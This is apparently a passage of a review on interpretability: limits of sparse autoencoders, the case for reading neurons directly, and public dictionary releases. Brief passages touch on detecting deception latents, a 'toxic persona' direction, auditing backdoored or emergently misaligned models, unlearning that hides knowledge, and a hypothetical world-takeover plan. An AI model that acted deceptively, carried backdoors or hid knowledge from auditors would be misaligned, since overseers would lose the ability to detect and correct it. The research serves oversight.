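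To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where the probe gave the right letter but none of that letter's latents fired. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if a latent partly aligned with the probe had a much larger effect on the answer than any other latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, since this method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction.

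Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve the problem of absorption, but Matryoshka SAEs reduce it, as described earlier. Researchers could also search for signs of absorption, because latent 1 reads −c but doesn't write it. For now, though, a latent's inactivity is weak evidence that its concept is absent. For example, a latent for deception could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

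### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference between an activation and its reconstruction could be random noise, or it could contain features that the dictionary lacks. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation predicts a large part of this error.

Missing latents would produce this kind of error. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature with direction d and strength s, the reconstruction lacks s × d, which a researcher can estimate by projecting the activation onto d. But other faults can also produce linearly predictable errors. For example, an SAE that returned every activation at 90% of its length would have a perfectly predictable error without missing any features. So the result is consistent with the dictionary being too small, but doesn't prove that this is the only problem.

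The rest of the error isn't a linear function of the activation. The same paper found that the size of a small SAE's error on a token predicts the size of a large SAE's error on that token, so tokens that are hard to reconstruct tend to stay hard as dictionaries grow. Using SAEs trained on earlier parts of the model reduced the nonlinear error somewhat.

The part missing from the reconstruction matters to the model, as GPT-4's worse predictions and the weaker probes for harmful intent showed. But an SAE can reconstruct activations well even with the wrong dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a perfect match was possible.

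When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all for the most frequent features. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, so training does little to correct it.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. The reconstruction scores did not show that one dictionary was nearly all wrong. This test is probably harder than the real problem, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere far more than 50 or 100 in the 4,096 dimensions of a model like Qwen3-8B. TopK's success also shows that not all SAEs have this fault.

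### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If an SAE found the features a model really has, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with one in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions, and called a latent shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On an MLP of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Even with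 nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents without a match were on average harder to interpret, but some had very good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would have missed it, because its assigned partner there had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

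Larger dictionaries agreed less, and so did SAEs with more active latents per token. Longer training helped. (Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of them may partly reflect the shared start.)

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which latents change between runs and how much those latents matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any latent there had a similar enough decoder direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

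Removing the unstable latents hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their firing less often. The unstable latents also responded more to spelling. Their descriptions contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

The latents that changed from run to run weren't just noise. Suppose a model represents 20 features as arrows at different angles in the same plane. The sum of the active ones is a point in that plane, and many other sets of arrows could produce the same point. One SAE might learn arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets span the plane, but none of their latents match, because even the closest arrows are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues tested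 this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared a plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents filled a smaller part of the space than the stable ones did, and it was largely the same part in every run. That part still had around 60% of the available dimensions, far more than the two in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

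With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar L0. To avoid this trade-off, the team pooled the latents from several runs, removed duplicates, started a new SAE from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well, but the method requires training several SAEs to get one.

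A stable dictionary can still be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss, so many independent runs may absorb the same features.

### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data leaves only one possible answer. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this to SAEs by requiring that two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data end up with nearly the same dictionary and give nearly the same codes (latent values) to every activation. Differences in the order or sign of the latents don't count.

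They prove that the first requirement doesn't guarantee the second. For some dictionaries, whenever one encoder reaches a given accuracy, another encoder reaches it too but activates different latents on some inputs. A dictionary of four directions in three dimensions shows how this can happen:

d₁ = (1, 0, 1)/√2, d₂ = (−1, 0, 1)/√2, d₃ = (0, 1, 1)/√2, d₄ = (0, −1, 1)/√2

The sums d₁ + d₂ and d₃ + d₄ both equal (0, 0, √2). An encoder could represent that activation exactly with either the first two latents or the last two, and both representations are equally sparse.

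A second theorem gives conditions that rule this out. The main one concerns any two activations. Take all the latents that are active on either of them, and let z be any list of values for those latents. Then the dictionary D must roughly preserve its length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The number δ measures how far the directions are from being at right angles to each other. The example fails the condition because the difference between its two descriptions, z = (1, 1, −1, −1), has a squared length of 4, but Dz is zero. Two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if the condition holds, the latents occur in varied enough combinations, and the reconstruction error is small. The possible difference between the SAEs shrinks to zero as the error does.

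Nelson and colleagues therefore made three changes to the TopK SAE. They let latents take negative values, added a penalty on dictionaries that break the length condition, and replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its codes over five steps. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time. Overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs of a pair, divided by the number active in either.

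| SAE | Error, artificial data | Overlap, artificial data | Error, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| With length penalty too | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder too | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

The full method almost solves the problem on artificial data, but on Pythia-160M no version beats TopK on both measures. Of the 40 latents active per token, two TopK runs agree on about 23. The best version raises this to about 31 but reconstructs less accurately. The pattern was the same on an image model. Nelson and colleagues blame the difficulty of training the five-step encoder on real activations. It's also possible, though they don't test this, that real activations aren't sparse sums of fixed directions.

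Barez and colleagues describe a different fix from 2026, in which Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the language model together with its SAE and kept the dictionary's directions at right angles to each other. This makes the codes unique, but the dictionary then describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

### Days of the week on a circle

A list of separate directions is a poor fit for quantities that vary continuously or in a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents days, years, temperatures and colours. The days of the week lay roughly on a circle and colours on a curved surface, which are both examples of smooth shapes called manifolds. The shapes also affected the model's output. When the team gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday,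 the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

A circle lies in a plane, so a few latents could describe every day by firing in different proportions. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. An SAE could instead have one latent for each part of the circle, which they call tiling. They trained five kinds of SAE and found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents that each covered part of a shape. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit and others on years in a particular decade. Reconstructing a shape well took far more latents than the shape has dimensions.

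Curved shapes may explain some of the failures of steering. If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Wednesday at (1, 0), strengthening a "Wednesday" latent moves the activation outwards to (2, 0), which is off the circle and no closer to Thursday. To reach Thursday, a researcher has to weaken one latent and strengthen another. Curved shapes may also contribute to seed instability, because a circle can be divided into arcs in many equally good ways.

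As a repair, the team tried to put the pieces back together after training. They fitted a statistical model from physics, the Ising model, to the pattern of which latents were on and off:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that describe the same shape should have strong links, positive or negative. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one the team hadn't looked for, about how imprecise a scientific measurement is. Comparing the latents' directions did not reveal the groups. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because latents that take part in several shapes blur the links.

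### The random-network control

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

For the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. Only a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared fell to near chance. The gap between trained and random copies was clearer in smaller models.

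One reason is that a random network still receives text. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of word features, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse list z with new directions WD, and an SAE can recover both. Latents for single words are easy to describe, as we saw earlier in the model with shuffled weights.

The latents did differ in a way the scores didn't measure. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits with more abstract concepts, while in the random copies they remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Latents from trained and random models also differ in how stable they are across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the latents still got high interpretability scores, but hardly any were stable.

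Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE. In some versions they froze the decoder or the encoder at random values. In another, they trained each decoder direction but kept its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing single facts, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The restricted SAEs are still partly learned. With a similarity of 0.8, a direction of length 1 can have a learned part of length 0.6, and the versions with one frozen half still train the other half.

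These controls undermine average scores as evidence that an SAE has found features the model learned. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show trained models lack such features. The controls also don't invalidate the results of individual interventions. If strengthening the "toxic persona" latent makes GPT-4o malicious, that direction affects GPT-4o's behaviour, however well a random dictionary scores on other tests. But the editing result shows that a direction can be useful for changing a model without being one of the units the model computes with.

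### Is there one true list?

Absorption and missing rare features are faults that better training might fix. The artificial tests had a right answer, and some designs came much closer to it than others.

It's less clear whether feature splitting has a correct level of detail. Chanin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The second SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

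Researchers disagree about what seed instability means. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms for the same model, they can't both be right. Bhalla and colleagues reply, in effect, that two ways of dividing the same curve can be equally valid. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

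Which side is right depends on the claim. If two dictionaries disagree, they can't both contain exactly the units the model computes with. But adding a direction from either one can still make the model refuse, just as two maps with different grids can both give correct routes. Most of the safety results described earlier are claims about the effects of directions. Researchers who hope to list everything in a model, and so prove that something dangerous isn't there, need a dictionary that contains the model's exact units.

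## The case for reading neurons directly

A model's neurons are exact units of its computation, and studying them doesn't require training anything extra. Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In 2026, several groups reexamined that evidence with newer models and better tools, and concluded that neurons are much easier to read than most of the field had assumed. If they are right, the original reason for adopting SAEs is weaker than it seemed.

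### What a neuron does in a current model

The neurons described earlier each compute one projection of the incoming vector and pass it through a simple function such as a ReLU. Most current language models have gated MLPs instead, in which each neuron computes two projections and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and g and u are two lists of the neuron's weights. SiLU, a smooth version of the ReLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If g · x is −3 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3.

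Each neuron also has one fixed output vector w, which is a column of the MLP's second matrix. The MLP multiplies every neuron's w by that neuron's activation a and adds the total to the residual stream:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

An SAE's decoder has almost the same form, but its sum only approximates the activation, while the sum over neurons is exact. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so each layer's neurons already amount to a dictionary with more entries than dimensions.

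A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add w or −w. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often interpret them separately.

### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. Researchers had compared SAEs with the individual numbers in the MLP's output, after the second matrix. Each of those numbers is a sum over all the neurons, so there is no particular reason to expect it to mean anything. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the second matrix mixes them.

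Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does" or "The athletes that the managers like do". The score m is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. To test a candidate circuit, they left its neurons alone, set all the others to their average values over the dataset, and measured how much of the preference remained:

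faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

A perfect circuit scores 1. The reverse test sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the rest alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, almost none of the preference should remain.

Arora and colleagues picked neurons by estimated effect, which is the change in a neuron's activation between the singular and plural sentences times the slope of m with respect to that activation. The usual method averages the slope over several steps between the two sentences, which is slow and often inaccurate in deep models. They instead froze the model's nonlinear functions at their values on the sentence, much as attribution graphs do, and got all the slopes in one pass.

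Measuring before the second matrix made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and the better slopes closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. (The same neuron at two tokens counts twice.) Circuits in two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

The 200-neuron circuit only had to carry the difference between singular and plural, because the neurons outside it kept their average values, which supply much of what the test sentences have in common. The result therefore doesn't show that 200 neurons are enough to write a sentence. The SAEs were tested the same way, so the comparison is fair.

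Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies without a transcoder. They asked a chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. They picked out 23 of these with informative descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same groups in a different model. Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

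The circuits are still hard for a person to read. For subject-verb agreement, the team started from the 1,000 most influential neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. The team calls for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

### The V-shaped neuron

In October 2026, Cammarata made a much broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He proposed, as a working hypothesis, that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition, including the examples he had helped publish in *Zoom In*.

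One of these was the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, which Cammarata now reads as a V-shape detector. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases help test the V-shape reading, since almost any two pictures have something in common, but a V-shape detector should also respond to pointed things that are neither cats nor cars.

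The V shape may not fully explain what the neuron responds to. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay says that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. It's also less obvious how a V shape explains the cat legs that Olah and colleagues listed in 2020.

The other example was the car detector whose output seemed to spread into dog neurons in the next layer. If the network were storing "car" in those neurons, some later neuron should recover it. Cammarata found no such neuron and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

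Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 to find out why its last layer had been so hard to read. Changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer from almost none to 99–100%. The network remained mostly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition would lead one to expect small networks to pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, so that one neuron handled many kinds of car where a larger network had several specialised ones. (This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, so reading neurons doesn't settle what the right level of detail is.)

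### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

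Some neurons also seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things because the observer doesn't recognise the text. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example of a neuron in a frontier model that fired on "pr", some Bengali, and web addresses encoded in what look like random characters. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and the Bengali also fit the pattern once translated.

In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. The results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters.

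According to the essay, these figures depend on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. They also depend on the cut-off below which the researcher ignores an activation. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, so a lower cut-off makes it look less focused. Cammarata considered leaving the numbers out, but early readers wanted at least a rough one.

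The 90% is far higher than the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, but that project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and used a different standard. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Because the model was the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come entirely from better tools and a different standard. We can't tell how much each contributed without applying both standards to the same neurons.

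### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. So most of the neurons' influence comes from their strong activations, which are also the ones that descriptions fit best.

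AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judging model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and put the predicted values in its place. This recovered 73% of the damage that the test could restore.
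- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron. The text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the weakest of these results, because random text contains few near misses. A description of "rivers" would pass even if the neuron responded only to rivers in France. The replacement test is harder to pass, since the predicted values replace the neuron's real ones inside the model. But it measures the damage from replacing a single neuron, and errors might add up if researchers replaced thousands at once.

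Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into modes according to which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons they affect. Most neurons have one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect, but some are polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It searched each model for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

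In every family of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still went up:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
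| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse if you count its shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert intact, and including it raises the share of active neurons they kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

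inneratom-ai also suspects that the router deserves some of the credit. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, the neurons there only ever receive similar tokens, and so look selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

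### What a neuron adds to the output

Most studies, including the ones that made neurons look hopeless to interpret, started from the text that makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what neurons contribute, reading their output vectors with a tool called the J-lens.

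One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program "John the Ripper" and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

A neuron's output vector changes only in strength and sign. If it combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both to the residual stream even when only one was relevant. Shone and Dunlap tested for this and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can pass this test and still fire on more than one kind of text, as the "John" neuron does.

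They then moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally stood for concepts related to it. Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, which had seemed to be a sign that facts are unreadable.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their top examples, descriptions and output vectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods.

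In the same study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. This needs no crosscoder, because fine-tuning changes the neurons' weights but leaves each neuron in its place. The test models included some with emergent misalignment and some with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, much as OpenAI's work on persona features suggested. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

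### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples are still polysemantic.

Recursive generalisation makes this hard to settle. If "iy" and "do it yourself" can count as one job because a chain of sensible steps connects them, a long enough chain could connect almost anything. Cammarata in effect replies that why things share a neuron matters more than how many do. That is fair if the question is how training works, but anyone monitoring a model for "do it yourself" needs to know that the neuron also fires on "iy", however it came to do so.

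Tests of prediction avoid some of this dispute because they check whether a description predicts the neuron's activations. So far, they mostly cover strong activations. Weak activations contribute little to the average loss on ordinary text, but so do rare behaviours, which could depend on weak activations without anyone noticing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a related objection about the choice of texts and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody has seen before.

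Naming the main thing that makes a neuron fire falls far short of explaining how the model reaches an answer. Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave open what they do together. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for each token, so a researcher can't check the combinations one by one. This helps explain why Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models, as *Media Monitor* (2026) reports.

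### Does this refute superposition?

Superposition could occur in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that this is likely in models that use most of their capacity. The residual stream is much narrower than the layers of neurons that write to it, so it needs compression more. If features overlapped in both places, interference would cause too much noise. In the earlier example of three arrows in a plane, the ReLU removed the false readings. Neurons without superposition could do the same for the residual stream.

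The new findings strengthen the case for superposition in the residual stream. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which write to a residual stream with room for only 4,096 directions at right angles. If most of those neurons stand for different things, the residual stream must carry more features than it has dimensions, unless many neurons write nearly the same few thousand things.

The evidence against superposition is strongest for InceptionV1, where Cammarata offers another explanation for each classic example and shows that a better architecture removes most of the mess. In language models, the evidence suggests that neurons rarely respond to arbitrary mixtures, at least when they activate strongly. These findings don't refute the broader hypothesis, since Elhage and colleagues never claimed that every part of every network uses superposition. In their toy experiments, superposition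 disappeared when features were common.

How easily neurons can replace a dictionary depends on where it is applied. Neurons are now an alternative to transcoders and to SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and they need no extra training, have no reconstruction error, and don't change with the seed of an SAE's training run. SAEs on the residual stream are harder to replace, because its individual coordinates have no special meaning. These SAEs also give much shorter descriptions. The 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 come to about 4,600 per layer, while the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs use 50 or 100 latents per layer. But the SAEs aren't held to the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, so their descriptions are shorter partly because they are less accurate.

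Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* never tested its gradient-based method with neurons in place of the transcoder's latents. They want researchers to make that comparison for every new dictionary method.

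## What is released, and how other researchers build on it

Many of the people who have tested SAEs did not train the dictionaries they tested. AxBench took its concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, for example, and Chanin and colleagues studied absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs. Google DeepMind had trained those dictionaries and put them online. Work like this depends on a chain of contributions, usually from several groups:

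1. A company publishes the weights of a language model. Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama are common choices.
2. A research group trains dictionaries on that model and uploads them, usually to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Google DeepMind and Alibaba did this for their own companies' models, and a team at Fudan University did it for Llama.
3. Programmers write free software that loads the model and its dictionaries together, such as SAELens for SAEs and circuit-tracer for attribution graphs.
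4. Neuronpedia, a public website, gives each latent its own page, where anyone can see what activates it.
5. Other researchers build benchmarks such as SAEBench, which show how the dictionaries compare.
6. Someone uses all this to find something new, which may lead a group to train better dictionaries.

### What a full set of dictionaries costs

A researcher who wants to follow a computation through a model needs dictionaries for many layers, usually all of them. Such a set can be as large as the model or larger. One of the models in *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and the wider SAEs for it have 131,072 latents each. With its two weight matrices and its biases, each SAE has

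2 × 131,072 × 2,048 + 131,072 + 2,048 ≈ 537 million parameters

The model has 48 layers, so the set has about 26 billion parameters, close to the model's own 30 billion. At four bytes per parameter, the set takes up about 103 gigabytes. Alibaba also trained a narrower set for the same model, which adds another 6 billion parameters.

Training the SAEs also takes a lot of compute. Those in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) took more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, or about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The SAEs have hundreds of billions of parameters in total, far more than that model, but each was trained on only 4 to 16 billion tokens, while companies train language models on trillions.

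Storage was also a problem, because eight billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 110 terabytes, and the whole project saved about 22,000 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations because they trained several SAEs on each set, with different levels of sparsity. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

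The second version, *Gemma Scope 2*, was bigger. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. Part of the growth comes from cross-layer transcoders, in which each layer's latents have a separate decoder for that layer and every later one. A 20-layer model needs 210 such decoders, and a 60-layer model needs 1,830. The release includes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest of the five Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

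Using a trained sparse autoencoder takes much less computation than training one. To find out how active one latent is on a token, a researcher multiplies the activation by one row of the encoder, which takes a few thousand multiplications. A group that wants to study something else can therefore use a released autoencoder instead of training its own. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning does to a model.

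Smaller groups can take on smaller projects. The Alibaba team led by He and colleagues trained its Qwen3 SAEs on 14 GPUs. Individual researchers such as David Chanin, Adam Karvonen and Andy Arditi have also published SAEs, often for just a middle layer of a model. Few outsiders can afford to train a set that covers every layer of a large model at several widths and levels of sparsity.

### The main releases

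The table lists the best-known collections, along with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues also published the SAEs they trained for *SAEBench*, so others could compare designs without retraining the SAEs.

| Release | Date | Language models | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2024 | GPT-2 Small | SAEs and training code | The SAEs for GPT-4, and GPT-4 itself |
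| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of the 27B model | Over 2,000 SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents, under a CC-BY-4.0 licence | The SAEs' training text |
| EleutherAI | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs and training code | Nothing known |
| Goodfire | September 2024 | Llama 3 8B | One SAE, through an online interface that has since closed | Many features that Goodfire considered harmful |
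| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs and transcoders with about 33,000 or 131,000 latents | Little, since even the SAEs' training text is public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 in all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and crosscoders for groups of four layers, under a CC-BY-4.0 licence | The training text for the base models' SAEs |
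| Qwen-Scope | Spring 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 SAEs with about 33,000 to 131,000 latents, under Qwen's own licence | The SAEs' training text |
| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | Open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B | Trained autoencoders and training code | The autoencoders for Claude, and Claude itself |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | The paper | Code and weights, at the time of publication |

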